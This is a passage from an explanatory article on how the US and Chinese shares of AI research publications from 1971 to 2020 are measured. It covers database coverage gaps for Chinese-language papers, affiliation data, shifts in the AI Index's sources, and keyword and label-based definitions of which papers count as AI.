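# US and Chinese shares of AI research papers, and their joint authorship, 1971–2020

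## What a national share of AI research measures

A country's publication share in artificial intelligence (AI) is the percentage of all AI papers in a given period that analysts credit to that country. Policymakers use these shares to compare national research efforts, and they watch the United States and China most closely. The shares are hard to measure because they depend on which papers are on record, which of those are about AI, where each one comes from, and how to credit a paper that comes from two countries.

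A country's share of AI papers measures only how much research it publishes. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cautions that the number of publications does not measure their quality. Okamura (2022), in *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'*, adds that a considerable amount of research, including classified work on security and defence, never reaches an open database. Methods that companies keep secret do not count towards a country's share either. A country could therefore lead the world in AI papers but trail in working systems, or the reverse, even if the count is accurate.

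### Papers, conferences and preprints

A research paper is a written report of research, headed by the names of its authors and their institutions. In most sciences, the authors send it to a journal, whose editor asks other specialists whether it deserves publication. This is called peer review. Authors submit conference papers by a fixed deadline for a similar review, in which about three reviewers read the full text and an area chair (a senior reviewer) weighs their scores. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors present it at a meeting and the organisers publish it in the proceedings, the conference's collected papers. A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server, such as arXiv, without waiting for review.

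Computer science, which includes most AI research, relies more on conferences for publication than other sciences do. In other sciences, a conference talk usually requires only an abstract, and the journal article that follows is the publication that counts. Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, measured the difference using a list of publication venues that Australian officials drew up in 2010 to assess the country's research. Computer science accounted for 4% of the 20,712 journals on the list and 76% of the 1,952 conferences. Part of that gap seems to exist because the specialists who covered computer science admitted many minor conferences, but the field still accounted for 56% of the conferences with the top grade.

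The same paper describes around fifty computer science conferences where acceptance is a notable mark of success. Journals are often willing to print a longer version afterwards, but researchers often do not write one, so the proceedings hold the only record of some advances. Defenders of this custom usually argue that journals take too long and that some conferences are harder to get into than many journals. The computer scientist Dino Mandrioli sets out both arguments in order to dispute them. He accepts that the custom exists but considers it a dangerous anomaly.

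Conferences matter in AI more for their prestige than for the number of papers they publish. According to charts in the AI Index, English-language AI research in computer science in 2024 comprised about 124,000 journal papers, 62,000 conference papers and 62,500 items on preprint servers and similar repositories. The best-known conferences are still very large. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, at 9,122 in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. A database that covers few conference proceedings would miss much of the work that AI researchers rate most highly.

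Preprints complicate the counting and dating of papers. Some become journal articles months or years later, and some never do. Okamura's study, for example, went online as a preprint on 8 November 2022 and appeared in the journal *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2023. A database that holds both versions counts the study twice unless it merges them, and it may date the study to either year. In a field with tens of thousands of preprints a year, duplicates and differences in dating can shift the yearly totals.

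### Affiliations and joint papers

A paper counts toward a country through its authors' affiliations, the institutions they list under their names. The country where an author's institution is located is called the author's affiliation country. Okamura calls this the "nationality" of a work, which can mislead because citizenship plays no part in it. A Chinese citizen who writes a paper as a doctoral student at Stanford adds to the American count, and an American professor who takes a post at Tsinghua University in Beijing adds to the Chinese count from then on. A national share therefore indicates little about where researchers grew up or trained, which matters a good deal for these two countries because so many Chinese scientists have studied and worked in the United States.

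In US–China comparisons, a joint paper is one with at least one American and at least one Chinese affiliation. Analysts use counts of these papers as a proxy for how much the two countries' researchers work together, because nobody keeps a register of collaboration. Joint papers are public and dated, they list the people and institutions involved, and analysts can count papers from 1975 in the same way as papers from 2015. Okamura relies on bibliometric studies (statistical studies of publications) that found internationally co-authored papers to be a reliable sign of collaboration.

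Katz and Martin (1997), in *What is Research Collaboration?*, argue that co-authorship is only a partial indicator of collaboration. Much of what researchers do for one another doesn't appear in a list of authors. A colleague abroad may comment on a draft, share a dataset or suggest the decisive experiment, and be named only in the acknowledgements or not at all. Projects that fail produce no paper. Katz and Martin also point out that collaboration between institutions or countries need not involve two people working together. A researcher with posts in both Boston and Beijing can list both, and a paper they write alone then counts as a joint paper.

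The opposite error occurs when a name appears on a paper without much collaboration behind it. In honorary authorship, the head of a laboratory may sign every paper it produces, or a senior figure may lend a name as a courtesy. Ponomariov and Boardman (2016), in *What is co-authorship?*, remark that analysts of science policy keep using co-authorship as a proxy for collaboration "despite knowing better", because the data are so easy to get.

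Recent conference rules give researchers a new reason to add an established co-author to a paper. Under the *2027 Author Guidelines* of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, researchers may submit only one paper on which no author has already had a paper accepted at a recognised venue, so adding one established co-author exempts a paper from the limit. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, capped submissions for 2027 at 20 per author. Arbuzov and colleagues report that one purpose of the cap was to stop people using co-authorship to get around a similar limit on newcomers. These rules cannot have affected papers written before 2021, but they are a reason for care with any data series that continues into the later 2020s.

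How much these errors matter depends on whether the question is about the level of collaboration or its trend. If honorary authorship accounted for one joint paper in ten every year, the measured level would be too high but the trend would still be right. Errors that change over time distort the trend too, and at least one large background change also affects it. Thelwall and Maflahi's *Research coauthorship 1900–2020* describes a continuous expansion of co-authorship over more than a century, so some growth in joint US–China papers was to be expected even if researchers in the two countries had no special interest in working together.

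### From a database to a percentage

Work on this subject repeatedly uses five sources of data. Scopus is Elsevier's subscription database of abstracts and citations, and Clarivate's Web of Science is its main commercial rival. Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG) was Microsoft's catalogue of scholarly works until it was retired at the beginning of 2022. OpenAlex, a free and open catalogue, replaced it that January and had about 240 million works by August 2023. The AI Index is an annual report that takes its publication figures from other sources, and since 2025 it has used OpenAlex. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) dates the index to 2017.

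Calculating a national share from any of these takes four steps, each of which depends on the one before. The first is choosing a database, which limits the count to the papers it holds. The second is defining the field, which determines which of those papers are about AI. The third is assigning each AI paper to one or more countries by reading its affiliations, and deciding what to do when there are none. The fourth is choosing a counting rule. Whole counting gives every country on a paper one full credit, while fractional counting divides a single credit among the countries or authors.

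A toy example shows how much each step can change a country's share. Suppose the world produces ten AI papers in a year. Authors in the United States write four, authors in China write three, one American and one Chinese author write one together, and two come from other countries. With complete data and whole counting, the American share is five papers out of ten and the Chinese share is four out of ten. The shares of all countries add up to 110% because the joint paper counts twice. Each of the other rows changes only one thing.

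| What changes | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: complete data, whole counting | 50% | 40% |
| Database: it lacks two all-American conference papers | 37.5% | 50% |
| Field definition: a narrower rule excludes two all-Chinese papers | 62.5% | 25% |
| Country: two all-American papers list no institution, but stay in the total | 30% | 40% |
| Counting: fractional, with half a credit each for the joint paper | 45% | 35% |

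An example with only ten papers exaggerates the effect, but the same pattern appears in larger sets. China overtakes the United States in two of these rows, although no researcher in either country has done anything different. A crossover year, the first year in which China's count or share exceeds the American one, therefore depends on the database and rules used to build the series. Two careful analysts can find different years and both be right about their own data.

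For the fourth row, an analyst may drop the papers without a known country from the total as well, which makes the American share 37.5% and the Chinese share 50%. Okamura excludes such papers, while the AI Index keeps them in the total under the label "unknown".

### The two research systems in the 1970s

In 1971 the United States had an established AI field, fifteen years after the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave the subject its name. The field was large for its time and concentrated in a few places, above all the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University. Its main funder was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Researchers could publish at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, first held in Washington in 1969, and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which began in 1970.

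China had very little of this. The Cultural Revolution, the political campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1966, had stopped university admissions for several years, sent many scholars to farms and factories, and halted most scientific journals. When universities took students again in the early 1970s, they chose them largely by class background and political recommendation. The national entrance examination returned only at the end of 1977, and the students who passed it started in early 1978. That March, Deng Xiaoping, by then China's dominant leader, told a national science conference in Beijing that science and technology were central to the country's modernisation.

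Contact with American research reopened at about the same time. China began to send students and scholars to the United States at the end of 1978, the two governments established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, and on 31 January Deng and President Jimmy Carter signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. For roughly the first eight years of the period, American and Chinese researchers had hardly any official means of working together. A growth rate for joint papers measured from those years has a base close to zero, so even a modest number of later papers would make it very large.

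Keisuke Okamura, a researcher at the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, chose 1971 as the starting point. Okamura's "Shrinking World" paper used OpenAlex to compare countries in 15 fields of science and engineering, including AI. A companion booklet, *Atlas of Science Collaboration, 1971–2020* (2023), maps the same fields for individual universities and institutes, using data Okamura collected in August 2023. Both count journal articles, conference papers, preprints, books and datasets, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Okamura says the aim is to capture the "momentum" of each country's or institution's output, and the *Atlas* includes a warning against treating volume as merit.

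Both works divide the half-century into the same four periods: 1971–1990, 1991–2000, 2001–2010 and 2011–2020. The periods follow the calendar, as Okamura notes, and take no account of economic, social or geopolitical change. The first is twice as long as the others, so its totals need halving before comparison with those of any later decade. It also combines the closed Chinese system of the early 1970s with the system of 1990, which had been sending students abroad for more than ten years. A rise or fall that begins and ends within one period does not show in the total, and only yearly figures can date it.

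## Which papers the databases hold

Elsevier and Clarivate select the journals and conference series in Scopus and Web of Science one by one. OpenAlex and its predecessor, MAG, use software that collects every record it can reach, and nobody vets the venues first. Both methods miss a large part of Chinese research, but the missing parts and years differ.

### Selection and harvesting

A board of outside academics advises Elsevier on which journals to add to Scopus, while Clarivate's own editors decide for Web of Science. Both companies look for peer review, regular publication, and English titles and abstracts, even when the articles are in another language. Papers from an accepted journal enter automatically. Preprints mostly stay out, as do journals that failed the review or never applied. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) cites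 earlier tests showing that both databases over-represent Western and English-language research and often leave out conference proceedings.

The databases' preference for English affects Chinese engineers more than American ones, who publish in English anyway. Chinese engineers can also publish in Chinese-language journals, but the databases are much less likely to count those papers. Chinese universities rewarded papers in the Science Citation Index, the core of Web of Science, with promotions and often cash until two government ministries told them to stop in February 2020. Some of China's growth in the commercial databases therefore probably comes from researchers switching to English for work they would have published in Chinese twenty years earlier.

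OpenAlex gets many of its records from Crossref, a non-profit agency where publishers register a permanent code for each paper (a DOI) together with its title, authors and date. It adds records from the medical index PubMed, from preprint servers and repositories, and from publishers' websites. It also inherited the contents of MAG, which Microsoft had gathered partly by crawling the web, as a search engine does. OpenAlex therefore includes preprints, datasets and proceedings that a selective database would exclude, which is why Okamura considered it better suited to fields like computer science.

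Harvested databases miss papers that have no open, machine-readable record, and many Chinese papers lack one. Chinese journals register their DOIs with two domestic agencies. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond openness* that these agencies ask for much less detail than Crossref and don't offer open bulk access to their records. Only 27% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex are listed there with a DOI.

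Dimensions, which the London company Digital Science launched in 2018, also starts from Crossref and PubMed, and adds details that publishers supply under contract. It covers more than Scopus or Web of Science, but because it relies on Crossref, it probably has much the same gap in Chinese journals.

### Chinese-language papers

The best-known check on this gap for AI comes from Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), three researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute. For *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, they searched Scopus for papers on "machine learning" with a Chinese affiliation and found 4,365. They then searched for the equivalent Chinese term in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest database of scholarly work, and found 10,733. They took this as a sign that the English and Chinese literatures were roughly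 equal in size. That seems to overstate the relative size of the English literature, since the CNKI figure is about two and a half times as large. But CNKI also holds theses and newspaper articles, which may account for part of the difference. Both counts also rest on a single search term, which covers only a small part of the field.

Across all the natural sciences, too, a count that leaves out Chinese-language journals would miss many papers. Zhang and colleagues cite official statistics for 2023, when those journals published about 997,300 articles and Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in the journals of the Science Citation Index, so the count would miss more than half of the combined output.

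OpenAlex also covers Chinese journals poorly. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Wanfang Data, a large Chinese supplier of journal articles where one of them works, using the 1,987 journals on Peking University Library's list of core Chinese journals. OpenAlex had 734 of the journals (37%). Wanfang counted 6.45 million articles in those 734 journals, of which OpenAlex held 1.55 million (24%). Coverage was best in biology, where OpenAlex had 70% of the journals.

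Chinese librarians file computing under "industrial technology", so that category is the relevant one for AI. OpenAlex had 34% of the category's journals and 27% of the articles in those journals. If the missing journals are about as large as the ones it has, OpenAlex holds about 9% of the category's articles. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the study also found 192,108 articles across all subjects that OpenAlex held without a usable journal code. Even so, most Chinese-language work on AI is missing from OpenAlex, as it is from the commercial databases.

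OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese-language papers varied greatly over time, which distorts trends more than steadily low coverage would. Zheng and colleagues counted papers in all fields from the ten most productive countries between 2000 and 2023. In OpenAlex, China's yearly output rose until it matched the American total in 2011, fell steeply until 2016 and then rose again. No other country in the group showed a similar pattern, and in Scopus and Web of Science China's output rose smoothly throughout.

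Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that OpenAlex had assigned foreign institutions to China and later corrected the mistake. They found 301 institutions listed as Chinese that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, checked the 50 largest by hand, and found that all were in China. For the second, they looked at journals and found about 4,500 that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016. These journals accounted for 41% of China's 2011 output, and 92% of those papers had come from CNKI. CNKI supplied 60% to 70% of China's papers in their data between 2003 and 2011, but only 35% by 2014 and almost none by 2016. When they removed the CNKI papers, the peak disappeared.

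The collapse most likely happened because CNKI restricted access from abroad, which would have blocked MAG's automated collection. Zheng and colleagues call their evidence for this circumstantial, since they could not inspect either system. Zhang and colleagues offer some support with their finding that more than 94% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex carry a MAG identifier, so OpenAlex has added few of its own.

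Okamura noticed the same N-shaped curve in many of the 15 fields in the "Shrinking World" study and suggested a different cause. In international statistics, the number of researchers in China fell from 2.11 per 1,000 workers in 2008 to 1.52 in 2009, and Okamura thought that this might have reduced output about two years later. But the number fell largely because China adopted a narrower international definition of a researcher in 2009. The fall also cannot explain why Scopus and Web of Science show no dip. The CNKI explanation is much stronger, although neither Zheng's team nor Zhang's examined AI separately.

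Restricting earlier OpenAlex data to English still left Chinese-language papers in the count. OpenAlex determined a paper's language from its title and abstract, and CNKI supplies these in English for many Chinese articles. Zhang and colleagues found that 92% of their Chinese-language articles were labelled as English, and Zheng and colleagues found that 99% of a sample of supposedly English papers from CNKI were in Chinese. OpenAlex has since improved its language labels.

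These records also distort figures on collaboration. Many articles from CNKI's English site list only the first author. If a researcher in Shanghai wrote a paper with a colleague in Chicago and published it in a Chinese journal, OpenAlex may show a purely Chinese paper. More importantly, the CNKI papers are overwhelmingly domestic in these records, so they raise the Chinese total while adding few joint papers. Joint papers as a share of all Chinese papers will therefore be too low up to 2011, and will then rise between 2012 and 2016 simply because the CNKI papers drop out.

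### Records from before 1990

Ish and colleagues found American AI papers in Scopus from 1962 onwards. The last year with no Chinese papers was 1980, and there were fewer than 100 a year until about 1990. Their search therefore found almost no Chinese papers from the first half of Okamura's earliest period (1971–1990). Much of this gap must reflect how little AI research China published, given the condition of its universities in the 1970s. The search also missed some papers because Ish and colleagues took their terms from software documentation and conference programmes of 2018 and 2019, and researchers in the 1970s used other words. Missing records explain some of the gap too. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex covers Chinese journals less well before 2000 than between 2000 and 2015.

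Web of Science has included authors' abstracts in its science index only since 1991. A search of titles, keywords and abstracts has much less text to match in earlier records, so it finds fewer AI papers from every country. If the US and China lose the same proportion of papers, their shares stay the same and the field only appears to grow faster than it did. But the losses may not be equal, and there are so few Chinese papers from those years that missing a handful would noticeably change China's share.

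Okamura plots a country's international collaboration rate only for years with at least 100 papers, which leaves gaps between about 1970 and 1990 for some countries and fields. The same minimum applies to joint US–China papers in the chart of how close the two countries were. This is sensible, but the study has much less evidence for the beginning of the half-century in its title than for the end.

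### Papers with no known country

Okamura excluded papers with no known country, assuming they followed the same trends as the rest. Of the 15 fields, agricultural engineering had the highest share of these papers, at 60% to 80% over recent decades. Even the fields with the lowest shares had 30% to 40% in recent years. Okamura writes in the main text that the share fell in every field over the half-century, but refers in a note to its upward trend.

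Estimates of how many AI papers lack a known affiliation or country vary widely. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory reports in its *OpenAlex Methodological note* that about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex have a known affiliation, which leaves about 49% without one. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists the country as unknown for 20.65% of AI publications in 2023. The two figures cover different sets of papers, since Stanford HAI counts only English-language computer science publications since 2013. OpenAlex may also infer the country from the author's other recent publications when a paper lists no institution. Even by the lower estimate, there were more than twice as many AI papers of unknown origin in 2023 as American ones.

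Excluding these papers probably skews the comparison by removing a larger proportion of Chinese papers than of American ones. Whether OpenAlex gives a paper a country depends heavily on the journal, and its coverage of institutions is poor for Chinese-language journals. Only 44% of the Chinese journal articles that Zhang and colleagues examined had an institution attached. Among the articles that matched a Wanfang record with institutions listed, OpenAlex had the right number of institutions for only 59%. By contrast, Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, studied more than 13 million articles from the journals of large Western publishers and found that the September 2025 version of OpenAlex had an institution for 95% of those published in 2023.

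The papers of unknown origin are also cited less than the others. In Stanford HAI's data for 2023, they were 20.65% of AI publications but received only 7.5% of the citations. This does not refute Okamura's assumption, which is about trends, but it suggests that the excluded papers differ from those that remain. The US count may be missing papers too. Okamura points out that arXiv does not require authors to give an affiliation, so a preprint that never reaches a journal can easily end up without a country. It is unclear which country loses more papers this way.

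Tests comparing OpenAlex with commercial databases generally find that the commercial ones record affiliations better. The most recent, *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026), matched papers in leading journals to German universities and institutes in both databases and investigated the matches found in only one. OpenAlex had no affiliation text for any author in 1,069 of the matches found only in Scopus, while Scopus had none in just 57 of those found only in OpenAlex. The researchers also checked six papers against the published articles and confirmed that OpenAlex had left out an affiliation or recorded a wrong one.

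The commercial databases have gaps too. Alonso-Alvarez and van Eck (2024), in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, found institutions missing from Web of Science as well as OpenAlex. They also noticed that Scopus tends to list a department, its faculty and its university as separate institutions, which would inflate a count of institutions but not a count of countries.

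### Records that change after retrieval

Okamura downloaded the data on four days between 25 October and 7 November 2022, when OpenAlex had about 239 million works. By the end of June 2024 it had 257 million. OpenAlex adds old papers as well as new ones, merges duplicates, and corrects dates, authors and institutions, so anyone who repeats Okamura's queries now will get different numbers for the same years. Readers can still check the original figures in the dataset Okamura deposited in Zenodo, a public repository.

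Databases sometimes assign a paper to the wrong year or disagree about its date. Zhang and colleagues found a 2012 article that OpenAlex dated to 2026. In the German comparison, 258 matches appeared only in Scopus because OpenAlex dated them outside the study period of 2020–2025, and 574 appeared only in OpenAlex because Scopus dated them to 2026. An error of one year hardly affects a ten-year total, but it can change the year in which one country appears to overtake another when the two are almost level.

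The largest revision came in November 2025, when OpenAlex replaced its whole system with a rewrite codenamed Walden. OpenAlex (2025) promised better references and language labels, and corrections within days instead of months. Faster corrections help most users but make results harder to reproduce. OpenAlex ran a website for comparing the old and new data, but closed it by mid-December because it had stopped updating the old version.

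Walden also added more than 190 million works, mostly datasets and items from repositories. According to *xpac*, OpenAlex's documentation page for this expansion, these records are generally lower in quality, so searches exclude them by default. A default search covers about 278 million works, and one that includes the expansion covers more than 470 million.

The rewrite made the problem of missing affiliations worse, at least at first. Jahn compared the same articles before and after Walden and found that the proportion of 2023 articles with an institution fell from 95% to 84%. Almost 1.3 million articles from 2018–2025 lost their affiliations. They included Elsevier articles from every one of those years, and 2018–2020 are the last three years Okamura covers. Elsevier and Springer Nature contribute to the problem by not passing affiliations to Crossref, but that cannot explain why records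 lost institutions they once had. In mid-December Jahn rechecked 500 Elsevier articles from 2025 that had lacked affiliations, and about a quarter now had one.

Conference papers matter more for AI. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the September 2025 version of OpenAlex with one from February 2026, for works published between 2018 and 2024. The number of journal records rose by 1%, while the number of conference records fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. The comparison does not show whether OpenAlex deleted these records or filed them under another type of source. If they were refiled, a count of all AI papers would be unaffected, but a count of conference papers alone would wrongly show a sharp fall.

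### The AI Index from 2018 to 2026

Journalists and officials quote the AI Index more often than any other source on this subject, and its figures have come from at least five different combinations of data sources. It has an edition for every year from 2018 to 2026 except 2020. The 2018 edition used keywords compiled by Elsevier to identify AI papers in Scopus. The 2019 and 2021 editions used both Scopus and MAG, so each report contained separate counts with different totals.

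From 2022 to 2024 the publication figures came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET merged several databases, removed duplicates and identified AI papers with a classifier it had trained on arXiv's subject labels. For the 2022 edition it combined Web of Science, Dimensions, MAG, CNKI, arXiv and Papers with Code (a website that linked papers to software), but counted only papers in English. For 2023 it added Chinese-language papers. For 2024 it dropped CNKI and Dimensions, added OpenAlex and two other open catalogues, and revised its classifier.

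Stanford HAI took over the work in 2025. It drew computer science papers from OpenAlex and sorted them with the CSO Classifier, a program that matches titles and abstracts to a list of research topics. It kept the same database and classifier for 2026.

| Edition | Source of the papers | Latest year counted | AI papers worldwide in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CSET, English only | 2021 | 334,000 |
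| 2023 | CSET, with Chinese-language papers added | 2021 | 496,000 |
| 2024 | CSET, without CNKI and Dimensions | 2022 | 242,000 |
| 2025 | OpenAlex, English-language computer science | 2023 | 243,000 |
| 2026 | OpenAlex, English-language computer science | 2024 | 258,000 |

Joining the figures in the 2023 edition to those in the 2024 edition would make the world's output of AI papers appear to halve in a year. The 2022 and 2023 editions differ by 162,000 papers for the same year, and the obvious reason is the decision to include papers in Chinese. The growth rate in the 2025 edition implies about 203,000 papers for 2022, 16% below the number in the 2024 edition, though Stanford HAI wrote that its new figures "differ slightly" from earlier ones.

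These changes affect China more than the United States. The count excluded Chinese-language papers in 2022, included them in 2023, and largely excluded them again once CSET dropped CNKI. A rise or fall in China's share from one edition to the next may therefore reflect only a change of source. Comparisons between years are safer within a single edition.

The 2025 and 2026 editions are the exception, since their totals for 2023 agree almost exactly. Their conference figures are less consistent, with the 2025 edition implying about 83,000 papers in 2023 and the 2026 edition showing 62,000 in 2024. Stanford HAI suggests that some recent papers had not yet moved from the preprint category to their final venue. The Walden rewrite could be another cause, if Stanford HAI took its data after November 2025.

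Both editions begin in 2013, so they cover only the last eight years of 1971–2020. They also begin while CNKI papers were disappearing from OpenAlex, a decline that ended in 2016. Stanford HAI reports that China's share of AI papers has risen steadily since that year. If mislabelled Chinese-language papers got through the English filter, they raised China's share in 2013–2015, so growth measured from 2013 will look slower than it was.

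## How a paper is judged to be about AI

No database comes with an agreed list of AI papers, so every analyst needs a rule for selecting them. Specialists disagree about where the field ends. For example, a hospital study in which patient records are analysed with an off-the-shelf neural network is AI under some definitions and medicine under others. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) reports that Elsevier asked outside experts to agree on a set of AI keywords for its own study of the field, and they could not.

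Precision and recall measure how well a rule selects AI papers. Precision is the proportion of selected papers that are about AI. Recall is the proportion of AI papers in the database that the rule selects. Suppose a database holds 1,000 AI papers and a rule selects 800 papers, 600 of them about AI. Its precision is 600/800, or 75%, and its recall is 600/1,000, or 60%. Analysts often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 67% here.

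The number of papers a rule selects equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision. For example, if there are 1,000 AI papers, a rule with a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.75 selects 800. Even a poor rule can give the correct share for a country if recall divided by precision is the same for that country as for the world. The share is wrong when the rule misses, or wrongly includes, proportionally more papers from one country than from the rest.

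### Keyword searches

A keyword search selects a paper if its title, abstract or list of keywords contains any term on the analyst's list. The search takes little work and is easy to repeat, but the result depends entirely on the list.

Ish and colleagues at RAND took their search terms from the January 2019 documentation of scikit-learn, a popular free library of machine-learning software, and from the topics of the tutorials and workshops at three large AI conferences in 2018 (NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI). They kept the terms they considered specific to AI, searched Scopus for each one, and added up the yearly results for each country. A paper that mentions both "machine learning" and "neural network" therefore counts twice, which they accepted as a simplification.

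They also found papers unrelated to AI. "Transfer learning" brought in psychology papers, and they worried most about "logistic regression", a statistical method common in medicine and the social sciences. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021) report in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* that 177,869 Web of Science articles from 2010 to March 2020 matched "logistic regression", and only 2% of them also matched any of ten core AI terms.

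Liu and colleagues chose their search terms more systematically. They started with 8,604 computing papers that used the phrase "artificial intelligence" and were not mainly about applications, and added 32,640 records from 19 specialised AI journals. They drew 214 candidate terms from the most frequent keywords in these papers. Ten of these terms, including "neural net", "expert system" and "machine learning", became the core search.

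The researchers then gave each of the other 204 candidates a hit ratio, the proportion of papers using the term that the core search also selected. They added terms scoring at least 70% to the list and rejected those scoring 30% or less. For each of the 84 terms in between, they read 25 abstracts that the core search had missed and kept the term if more than half were about AI. "Multiple kernel learning" passed with 25 out of 25, while "adaptive learning" failed with 12. The abbreviation "AI" had a hit ratio of only 17%, partly because it also stands for artificial insemination. The finished search has 99 terms and also selects everything in the Web of Science subject category for AI.

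### Why modern keywords miss early AI

Much AI research in the 1970s and 1980s was symbolic, meaning that researchers wrote down facts and rules and had programs reason with them. Most current systems instead learn statistical patterns from data. Typical subjects of symbolic research were theorem proving, planning, knowledge representation and expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Scikit-learn, a library for statistical learning, has no tools for any of these. Ish and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours the modern view of AI in the American technology industry, and that it may miss more research from earlier years.

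The hit ratio creates a similar bias. Liu and colleagues calculated it from papers published since 2010, and most of their core terms concern machine learning, so a term from symbolic AI scores low unless recent papers use it alongside those terms. "Knowledge representation" scored 20%, "logic programming" 15% and "automated reasoning" 13%, and all three were excluded. The bias is smaller than in RAND's case because "expert system" is a core term and the subject category includes papers from AI journals regardless of their wording. Their published series also begins in 1991, after the heyday of symbolic AI.

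Keyword lists are less accurate for papers even a few years older than the list. Dunham and colleagues tested a list of 100 terms that CSET drew up in 2019. Its F1 score was 61% for papers from that year and fell steadily for earlier years back to 2010. Such a list is unlikely to work well on papers from 1975.

A list like RAND's therefore undercounts American AI papers from the 1970s and 1980s. This hardly affects the comparison with China, which published almost no AI papers in those decades. The effect on the American share of world output is less clear, because it depends on where the missing papers came from. American laboratories led in expert systems, but logic programming developed largely in Marseille and Edinburgh, and Japan made it the basis of its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982.

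To get a rough idea of the size of the effect, suppose the world published 1,000 AI papers in a year. Of these, 600 were symbolic, 65% of them American, and 400 were not, 50% of them American. The true American share would be 59%. A modern list that included all 400 of the other papers but only 200 of the symbolic ones would miss 40% of the field, but the American share would fall only to 55%. If the symbolic papers were less American than the others, the share would rise instead.

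False matches also matter more in the early years. RAND's search terms include "factor analysis" and "discriminant analysis", which psychologists and biologists used long before machine learning was popular. Because few papers from the 1970s use modern AI terms, statistical work from other fields may make up a good part of the search results for that decade. If so, measuring growth from those years means comparing two different mixtures of subjects.

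### Journal categories and conference lists

The simplest rule is to classify a paper by where it was published, regardless of its content. Scopus gives every journal and conference series one or more codes from its All Science Journal Classification, and each paper inherits them. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) uses the code for AI and counts 274,096 Chinese articles and 133,601 American ones for 2003–2022. Because multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* have no single subject, the US National Science Foundation, which the board governs, also uses an algorithm to classify each of their articles separately.

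Journal categories miss most AI papers in journals on other subjects. Lu, Tang and Zhou (2023), in *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, measured this for the equivalent category in Web of Science. Two computer science students labelled 4,000 papers by hand, and an AI specialist settled the cases they could not agree on. Of the sampled papers in the category, 93% were about AI (its precision), with exceptions such as work on chemometrics (the statistical analysis of chemical data). The category included only 33% of the AI papers in the sample (its recall).

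The omission also grows over time. By Lu and colleagues' count, the category contained 14.4% of AI papers in 2022, after its share had fallen for a decade because AI methods were spreading into engineering, medicine and other fields. A series based on the category therefore shows slower growth than one that includes applications.

A definition based on leading conferences is narrower still. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) count only papers from 13 top conferences, a total of 106,622 for 2000–2024. This suits a study of the most prestigious research but would measure a country's total output poorly.

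The ranking of the two countries depends on which papers are counted. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) uses 88,305 papers that CSET collected from 13 leading conferences, all published since 2010. American institutions appeared on 45% of them and Chinese institutions on 25%. In CSET's much larger collection of papers of every kind, China was well ahead in AI under all four definitions that Schoeberl and colleagues tried.

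### Labels assigned by software

Okamura relied on labels that OpenAlex had already attached to each paper. These labels, called concepts, formed a tree of 65,026 subjects on six levels, from broad fields such as computer science (level 0) to narrow techniques. The scheme came from MAG, and the OpenAlex team trained a program on MAG's labels to continue assigning them, as OpenAlex's *End-to-End Process for Concept Tagging* explains. The program used a paper's title, abstract and other details to score each concept.

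Okamura counted a paper as AI if it was labelled with the level-1 concept "artificial intelligence" or any related concept at level 2 or deeper, such as "deep learning" or "artificial neural network". This method includes many papers on applications that a journal category would miss, but a single wrong label can also bring in a paper from another field.

OpenAlex's *Concepts (deprecated)* says that the labels varied in accuracy, especially at the deeper levels, which Okamura's definition includes. Whenever the program assigned a concept, it also added the broader concepts above it, so papers often received general labels with low scores. OpenAlex replaced the scheme in 2024 and stopped updating the old labels.

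Schoeberl and colleagues ran the closest test of this approach, using MAG's labels rebuilt for their own collection. They counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. The rule had 80% precision and 64% recall against arXiv's subject labels, but it picked out only 44% of the papers from leading AI conferences. Okamura's rule accepts more labels, so its recall is probably higher and its precision lower.

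OpenAlex now uses about 4,500 topics. It worked with Leiden University's centre for science studies to group papers that cite one another, had a language model name each group, and matched each group to a subfield in Scopus's classification, where AI is subfield 1702. A classifier then gives each paper one primary topic based on its title, abstract, citations and journal name. A study that uses deep learning to read X-rays may well be classified under radiology, so a count based on primary topics leaves out many applications of AI.

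Computer vision has its own subfield, 1707, so an analyst who selects only 1702 misses much of the research on image recognition, which most specialists consider part of AI. This probably lowers China's share, because China is particularly strong in computer vision. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) found that China overtook the United States in highly cited vision papers in 2017, but had still not done so in language processing by 2019.

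### Classifiers trained on labelled papers

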